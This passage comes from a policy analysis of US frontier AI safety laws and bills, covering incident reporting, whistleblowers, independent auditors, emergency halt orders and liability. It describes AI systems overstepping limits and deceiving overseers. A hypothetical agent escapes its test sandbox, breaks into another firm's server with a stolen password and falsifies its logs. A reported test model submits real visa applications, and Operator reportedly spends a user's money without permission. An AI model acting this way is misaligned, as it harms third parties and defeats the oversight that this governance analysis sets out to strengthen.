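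The definition of a critical safety incident in the June draft of the Great American AI Act did not require actual harm, but it left out deception by a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act would also make incident reporting a federal duty.

### Protecting whistleblowers

SB 53 does not provide for inspectors, so if a company skips a test that its framework requires and does not disclose this, the Attorney General may find out only if an employee reports it.

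SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who makes a protected disclosure, or from using a contract or policy to prevent one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules. The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not to journalists.

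Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, through a notice that is always on display or in writing once a year. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in them.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can order the company to stop while the case continues. An employee who was dismissed, for example, has to show that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. SB 53's million-dollar penalty does not apply to retaliation, so this part of the law depends largely on employees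 being willing to sue.

The main limit of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although earlier drafts had one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A general state law protects New York employees who report legal violations or dangers to public safety. But they lack the notices and anonymous reporting channel that California requires, which may matter most to someone who has a concern but no proof.

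### What the AI Incident Reporting Act would add

In June 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal bill that deals only with reporting. It had one sponsor and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said the bill would give the government a "reliable window" into dangerous capabilities without dictating how companies innovate, the Gladewater Mirror reported in *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

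The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover. The department could set thresholds by capability, so a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could count. A covered developer would have seven days to report any of the following, whether or not anyone was hurt:

- a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its testers, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems;
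- someone steals model weights or makes an attempt with a credible prospect of success, or a model tries to copy weights out by itself;
- a model has capabilities that could materially help with major cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- a model shows, without prompting, that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research, in a way that the developer believes could seriously affect national security or public safety;
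- one of these incidents or harms was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck prevented it.

The last item covers near misses in which something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented harm, such as a third party stepping in or a user lacking the skill or intent to do damage. Suppose a developer accidentally leaves a model's weights on an open server for a weekend and nobody finds them. Nobody has stolen the weights or tried to, and neither state law requires a report. Moran's bill would require the developer to report the mistake if theft had been reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk.

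Reports of near misses are useful because the same failure may do harm the next time, and because near misses are usually more common than disasters. NASA has collected confidential reports of them from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

Moran's bill offers developers a similar bargain. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that submitted it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty and for preventing a risk to national security or public safety. The second exception is so broad that it is hard to say how much protection a developer would have. A victim could still sue using evidence obtained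 independently of the report.

The penalty for not reporting would be much higher than in either state. Commerce could impose a penalty of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence, so a report ten days late could cost $20 million. The department could also issue subpoenas and inspect company records. But the public would learn less than under the state laws. The bill requires no published framework or model report and no annual summary, and it has no whistleblower protections. Commerce would have to inform congressional leaders and certain committee chairs of each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the report involved an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

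### One escape under three texts

Suppose a large frontier developer tests an agent's programming skills in an isolated environment. The agent finds a flaw in the isolation, reaches the internet, and uses a stolen password to enter another company's server and copy some files. Nobody is hurt. The developer discovers this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. Assume that Moran's bill has become law by then and that Commerce has designated the model.

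The escape looks like a loss of control, which SB 53 counts only if it causes death or injury, and it caused neither. Nobody has taken the developer's weights, and the damage is far below $1 billion, so the remaining possible ground for a report is deception. If the agent only went through a gap in the isolation, the developer has nothing to report. If it also falsified its logs to hide what it was doing, the developer has to decide whether this showed materially greater catastrophic risk and, if so, report it by 16 March. The same analysis would apply in New York, but if the developer recognised the incident at once, it would have only until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report it.

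Moran's bill would require a report by 8 March in either case, because the agent got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to a system.

| Text | Must the developer report? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the agent deceived the developer and showed materially greater catastrophic risk | California Office of Emergency Services | 16 March |
| RAISE Act | Only on the same condition | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 4 March, 9 a.m. |
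| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Yes | US Secretary of Commerce | 8 March, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing |

None of the three texts would require the developer to tell the company whose server the agent entered, though other laws might. If the developer did not report the escape, a member of its safety team in California could still report it to the Attorney General, provided the employee reasonably believed the escape revealed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

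The answer under Moran's bill would be less certain if the developer had been testing the agent's hacking ability, as OpenAI was before the Hugging Face breach. The bill exempts behaviour that arises solely from a test designed to elicit it, if the model is not in commercial use and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly if it were. A developer might claim this exemption because it had asked the agent to hack, but the claim looks weak, since the agent was asked to attack targets inside the test, not another company.

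A milder real case shows where even the broader bill might fall short. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, in which a model the company was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found and used the real one on a live government website. The department processed none of the applications.

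Nobody was hurt and Hoefer mentions no deception, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. Moran's bill might not have required one either, since the model used a live website and may not have bypassed any safeguard. Anthropic told the government anyway. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, though no federal statute yet requires it.

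## The case for independent audits and a power to halt models

SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on developers to describe their own conduct accurately. If a company reports that its model could not help testers design a pathogen, neither law provides for an outsider to repeat the test. The laws also give the state no specific power to stop a company from using a model, even if the company reports that the model could help. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would provide both an outside check and a power to halt models.

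### Why supporters want outside checks

A developer that tests its own model has reasons, such as a launch date or a rival's product, to read an unclear result favourably. An outside assessor who could inspect the developer's records and interview its staff might also find tests that the published report left out. US law has relied on similar reasoning since the 1930s, when it began to require outside accountants to check the accounts of companies that sell shares to the public.

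Supporters of the FRONTIER Act add that fixed rules would soon be out of date. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements compiled by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so the government should license competing verifiers who can update their methods. Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects outside evaluation to show the government how companies use their models internally.

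An audit that found a serious danger would do little good if nobody could act on it. Support for a power to halt models extends beyond safety groups. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, called in November for government authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

The federal government has already halted models without such a law. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic attributed the suspension to export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argued that the episode showed the need for a transparent and legally sound way to deal with dangerous models.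 A statute could set out what evidence the government needs, how long a halt can last and how a company can challenge it.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as the first title of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. That title would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to hire licensed auditors every six months to check their compliance with those frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would have overseen the system, and the audit and disclosure duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

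Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while consumer and labour groups criticised it, mostly over preemption. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

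Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act. The announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), carries the names of three Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Republicans, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

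The new bill narrowed preemption, dropped the three-year expiry and replaced CAISI with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though he thought it would be hard to pass.

### Three tiers of developer

The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including affiliates. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

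| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an IVO for continuous assessment |

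A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. The spending test excludes companies that earn a lot from other businesses but do little AI development. But the revenue test could also exclude a dangerous laboratory. A company that spent $12 billion on a powerful model for its own use and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, where it would not need a safety framework or an auditor.

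The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, but the law could stop covering dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. The Under Secretary would need a new act of Congress to cover it.

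The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does because it does not require that anyone was hurt. A developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model. The earlier example, in which an agent escaped a test and copied another company's files, would probably qualify, although the bill does not define "loss of control" either.

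### Two kinds of outside check

In the yearly compliance audit, an auditor checks whether a large developer has done what it promised in its safety framework. The auditor must have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, although the developer can insist on security measures such as a ban on copying documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

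A company could pass this audit by faithfully following a weak framework. To address this, the bill would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for every framework and an IVO judge whether the very large developers' safeguards are good enough.

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods and how it would keep them current. It could inspect the same kinds of material as a compliance auditor, and it would have to examine both what the developer releases and how the developer uses models internally. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not edit it first.

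The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any corrections the IVO recommended, and the IVO would have seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. If new information undermined a favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check another IVO's results.

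Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the bill also provides a check on redactions. A developer that removed material from a framework or model report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. If officials thought the developer had cut too much from an IVO's report, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the cuts.

The bill is less clear about what happens after a bad report. It would penalise a developer for refusing access, failing to respond or misleading the government, but it does not expressly require the developer to carry out an IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action. Without such rules, a developer could publish an unfavourable report, say that it disagreed and carry on, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

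### Weighing benefits against risks

The IVO would judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this to mean that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. In its simplest form, a model passes if

probability of benefits × value of benefits > probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe

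Suppose an IVO is almost certain that a model will bring benefits of $20 billion a year and estimates a 1% yearly chance that it will cause a catastrophe costing $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, so the model passes. If the chance were 5%, the expected harm would be $25 billion a year and the model would fail until the developer reduced the chance to below 4%.

Supporters can argue that this test is realistic because a rule that allowed no risk would forbid every powerful model. The test also lets an IVO consider a model's use in medicine or cyber defence along with its dangers. But nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe with much confidence. A second IVO that put that chance at 10% would estimate an expected harm of $50 billion and reach the opposite verdict on the same evidence.

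The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and it does not require every cheap precaution. In the first case, a $10 million safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would save $2.5 billion a year in expected harm. The model passes without it, so the definition gives the developer no reason to add it. A better test would require the developer to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent, and would also require the model's overall benefits to exceed its risks.

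### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A narrow order might block a model's hacking tools without affecting ordinary customers' access, or allow use only with specified safeguards. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so that a developer could not evade the order by renaming a copy.

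The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this lets the Secretary act on a risk that exists today, even if the harm might be years away. A court might read the definition more narrowly because of the word "imminent". The difference matters for a model that could evade human control, because the risk may exist long before anyone can say when the model will do harm.

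The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and it would last up to 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary would have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. A final order would require a written finding giving the facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the danger had passed.

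A developer could challenge a provisional order before the Secretary, but courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until there was a final order. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the facts had justified it. The Secretary could not issue another order on the same facts, however, which limits the potential for abuse.

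The federal district court in Washington, D.C. would hear challenges to final orders. It could overturn an order that was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This is the usual test for agency decisions, and it gives officials considerable leeway. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The developer could appeal the court's ruling to the D.C. Circuit.

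These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still restrict one on a genuinely different ground, so the clause might not have prevented the export-control action against Anthropic.

An emergency order would also come too late for a model whose weights were already public. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer, but not someone who had downloaded the weights and was running them independently.

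### One finding, from referral to final order

A developer with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months passes both tests for the top tier. If its revenue were $4.9 billion, it would be in the middle tier, and no IVO would examine its models.

Suppose the bill has become law and, on 1 October 2029, the developer's IVO determines that a model in internal use poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who must consider an order but does not have to issue one. In this case, the Secretary decides there is no time for a warning and serves a provisional order on 5 October.

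| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | The IVO makes its finding |
| 4 October | The IVO's 72 hours run out |
| 5 October | The Secretary serves the provisional order |
| 15 October | The developer applies for a hearing on the last permitted day |
| 14 November | The Secretary's deadline for deciding the case |
| 16 November | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 14 February 2030 | The final order lapses unless renewed |

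The Secretary cannot issue the final order until the hearing is decided, and the provisional order expires on 19 November. If the decision comes on the last permitted day, the Secretary has five days to replace the provisional order with the final one. A developer that applied for a hearing on 6 October would get a decision by 5 November, and the provisional order would then lapse no later than 12 November, a week after the decision. In the timetable above, the model is restricted for 132 days without a renewal.

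If the developer refused to let the IVO see its records, it would owe up to $1 million a day, or $30 million after 30 days. The maximum for ignoring the emergency order would be $10 million a day, or $300 million over the same period.

The higher penalty exceeds this developer's revenue, which averages about $5.5 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could treat $10 million as a cost of business. The criminal penalty may matter more to a company that size. Anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

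### Other proposals in Congress

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revision's best-known change is a switch to floor preemption, and its full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

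The July bill already requires IVOs to examine internal use, but a specific duty would make it harder to overlook when a model begins to improve its successor. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan may not need his support in the House, where Democrats have a large majority, but losing the bill's lead Republican would make it harder to find four Republican votes in the Senate.

Another bipartisan House group, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have drafted a bill on catastrophic risk with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International. A bill backed by the Republican leader would have a much better chance of overcoming a filibuster than one written only by Democrats.

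Anthropic has also given lawmakers a draft bill. Politico first reported it on 16 October, and a company spokesperson then confirmed that it "represents the proposals" in a policy framework Anthropic published in June, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The draft remained private, so most of what is known about its terms comes from press reports.

Under that draft, developers would test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and submit to regular review by outside evaluators. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The June framework would apply to companies training very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their AI research budget exceeds $1 billion a year, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).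 Because meeting either threshold is enough, the framework would cover the laboratory with no sales that the FRONTIER Act leaves in its bottom tier.

The halt power in Anthropic's proposal would be weaker, however. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other federal body could suspend one. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. As reported, that list leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes. Bullock thought the proposal was reasonable and went beyond what other leading developers had done, but was weaker than the House bill.

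Anthropic has an interest in limiting the government's power over its products. It also has reason to distrust unchecked official discretion, since the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced the suspension of its models in June. Requiring a judge's approval need not cause a long delay, because federal courts can issue temporary orders within hours. A reasonable compromise would let the Secretary act immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within a few days.

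Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an outline he published on 30 November. He proposed risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, and government authority to block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This would give evaluators time to examine a model before it affected the next one, which a six-monthly report might not do.

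### Audits in state law

California considered requiring audits before Congress did. Earlier versions of SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed that section before passing the bill.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with the auditors. Early versions of SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The FRONTIER Act makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers and gives them no such protection. Its grounds for revoking an IVO's licence, such as outdated methods or a loss of independence, closely resemble those in SB 813.

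AB 1405, as introduced, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register is cheaper to run than a licensing system, but enrolment alone does not show that an auditor is competent.

The Future of Privacy Forum noted that Illinois lawmakers had already passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, by the time the June draft appeared. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets.

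### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and pay its own IVO. An IVO that gave harsh reports might lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Accounting has had the same problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Andersen then failed to prevent the accounting fraud that led to Enron's collapse in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors and barring them from selling most other services to the companies they audit.

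An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013, tested a stronger remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

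Smokestack emissions are far easier to measure than catastrophic risk, so a second inspector could catch a false emissions reading more easily than an overly generous judgement about an AI model. The experiment also combined several changes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Even so, it suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report.

The FRONTIER Act includes part of this remedy. The Under Secretary would set conflict-of-interest rules and could order a repeat assessment, and an IVO that approved inadequate safeguards could lose its licence. But the developer would still choose its assessor. Congress could fix this fairly cheaply by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from fees charged to developers.

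The bill also shields a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This shield weakens Freedman's promise of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Supporters can argue that nobody would take the job without it, because a firm with 50 employees could not survive a billion-dollar claim. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability, so that a careless one would still owe some damages.

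### Too few qualified auditors

Few organisations have the staff to assess a frontier model, and many of the people with the right experience work for the developers. If six companies each needed 15 full-time assessors (assumed figures), the system would require 90 specialists who also meet the independence rules. CAISI, which has trouble hiring, would compete for the same people.

The bill allows time for the profession to grow. It lets IVOs subcontract specialised work, such as biological testing, and requires Congress's audit office to report each year on whether there are enough IVOs. The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the first licence followed on 1 April 2028, existing top-tier developers would have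 until 1 April 2029 to retain an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until that October.

Licensing a single IVO would start the countdown to the audit duty for every company in the top tier, even if that IVO could serve only one of them. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, supports the bill but wants assurance that state laws will remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. The halt power would take effect as soon as the bill became law, so the Secretary might have to use it before any IVO existed to supply evidence.

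### A thinly defined federal office

The Under Secretary would write the rules, license the IVOs and receive incident reports, yet the bill creates the post in a single definition. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, but the bill sets no qualifications, fixed term or protection from dismissal. It also authorizes no money for the office. Developers' fees would cover the cost of the register, but not the cost of licensing IVOs or reviewing their reports.

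Supporters could reply that appropriators can fund the office later and that public rulemaking will limit arbitrary decisions. For emergency orders, the Secretary would also have to notify Congress within three days and publish final orders. These safeguards do much less about a Secretary who refuses to act than about one who acts too readily. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice, and no deadline applies to an IVO's referral. State attorneys general who signed up to receive such referrals would know about the danger, but the bill would not let them order a halt.

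President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", according to CNA, and a commerce secretary who shared that view might never issue an order. Congress could require the secretary to answer every referral in writing within, say, seven days. The secretary could still decline to halt a model, but Congress would have a record to examine if the decision proved wrong.

### No protection for whistleblowers

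An IVO can ask for records only if it knows or suspects that they exist, so employees who know what is missing could be its best source. The June draft included whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act has none. Employees could use the confidential channel that the Act gives the public for reporting incidents, but they would have no remedy under the Act if they were fired for doing so.

Committee jurisdiction may explain the omission, since the FRONTIER Act contains only the parts of the June draft that the House commerce committee handles. Obernolte and Lieu had also introduced a separate AI whistleblower bill in 2025. But if Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, engineers outside California would have to rely on whatever general whistleblower protections existed. Adding SB 53's ban on retaliation, and extending it to anyone who speaks to an IVO, would impose little burden and make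 it harder to deceive auditors.

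## The case for liability

The FRONTIER Act would have outside assessors and a federal official judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, whereas a liability rule lets the developer choose its own precautions and makes it pay the victims if those precautions fail. Liability appeals to people who disagree about most other AI policy. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has sponsored two Senate bills that would create new grounds for suing developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, would rather rely on existing liability law, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

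### Why supporters want liability

Developers know more than regulators about how their models fail and what it would cost to prevent those failures. Suppose a company could keep an agent from breaking into other firms' computers by isolating it more tightly, monitoring it with a second model, or changing its training. A regulator who did not know the costs might require tighter isolation when monitoring would work as well for a tenth of the price. A developer that had to pay for the damage from break-ins would have a reason to compare the options and look for better ones, and the regulator would not need to know the options in advance.

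This matters more for agents than for ordinary software, because nobody can list everything an agent might do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) says that agents have open-ended abilities and make autonomous decisions in unpredictable settings. Its example is Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent that reportedly spent a user's money without permission.

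At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that if companies knew they would be liable, "maybe they pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train their agents, MeriTalk reported. He wants AI developers to meet the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

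Liability also compensates victims, which audits and disclosure do not. If an AI agent attacks a hospital, the hospital bears the cost unless it wins a lawsuit, even though it had no say in how the developer built the agent.

The incentive created by liability weakens as the potential disaster grows, because a company cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance. It also depends on whether victims can win in court, which depends on what they have to prove.

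### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Negligence is the ordinary law of carelessness. A victim generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises, as Keith (2026), in *Panel*, explains. American judges often describe a reasonable precaution with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

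cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose better isolation would cost $1 million and cut the chance of a break-in that causes $100 million of harm from 3% to 1%. It would prevent an expected $2 million of harm, so a developer that left it out would probably be careless. If the isolation cost $3 million, leaving it out would be reasonable, and a victim who sued for negligence would get nothing.

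Product liability applies to companies that make or sell defective products. A product can be defective because it was made incorrectly, designed unsafely, or sold without adequate warnings. Copies of a model are identical, so most AI cases would concern design or warnings. Many American courts require victims to prove a design defect by identifying a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger.

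Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law has long applied it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. It also applies to some defective products, though the victim still has to prove the defect.

In the isolation example, a strictly liable developer would pay the $100 million for a break-in whatever the isolation cost. It would still not buy the $3 million version, which would save only $2 million in expected damages. But it would have to count the remaining 3% chance of a break-in as a $3 million cost of running the agent, and would shelve the agent if it was worth less than that. A developer liable only for negligence would not have this reason to shelve it, because if the developer took reasonable care, the victims would bear the remaining losses.

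The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has used this reasoning in a model bill for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm by treating frontier AI as an "ultra-hazardous activity". According to the bill's findings, such harm could be too large for any victim or user of the model to absorb or insure against.

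Under all of these rules the victim must also prove causation, by showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct or the defect, and that it was a reasonably foreseeable kind of result. Both are hard to prove when a criminal deliberately misuses a model. The developer can argue that the criminal would have caused the same harm with a rival's model, and that the criminal's own decision was the real cause. The Institute for Law & AI told senators in 2023 that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse.

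When an AI agent breaks into a computer unprompted, there is no human criminal to blame, which makes causation simpler. But the developer usually has the logs of what the agent did. A victim can demand them once a lawsuit is under way, though it may need some of that evidence earlier to write a convincing complaint.

### What existing law covers

No federal statute specifically covers liability for AI agents, but a company cannot escape responsibility by saying that its software acted alone. An influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Developers also cannot count on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) says the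 law is generally acknowledged not to cover generative AI, because the company's own model helps produce the content.

The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is poorly suited to runaway agents. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue, but they generally have to prove that someone intended to gain unauthorized access. Dickinson Wright points out that such intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The CFAA also bars lawsuits for the negligent design of software.

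A victim could sue for negligence under state law instead, but most states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. Someone injured by a careless driver can recover lost wages, but a shop that loses customers because the crash closed the road usually cannot recover its lost sales. Similarly, if an AI agent shuts down a company's systems without damaging physical property, the company might have trouble recovering lost revenue.

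Product liability depends on whether a court regards AI as a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida accepted that a chatbot app could be a product and let a claim over a teenager's suicide proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), another model state bill, says in its findings that product rules written for physical goods have given inconsistent results when applied to software.

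Contracts can shift the cost of harm from AI providers to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's commercial terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term does not bind a third party harmed by the AI, but it can stop the customer from recovering the cost from the provider.

Two plaintiffs are testing whether existing law can hold OpenAI liable for its agents and products. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that an outside party has approved.

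Victims can sue, as Bessent and Sacks say. But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. Judges decide one case at a time, so a clear answer could take years. Until then, developers can only guess which harms they would have to pay for, which undercuts the argument that existing law already gives them the right incentives.

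### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would settle the question of whether AI is a product by declaring that it is. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court. They would have to prove that one of the following caused the harm:

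- the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system;
- the developer failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
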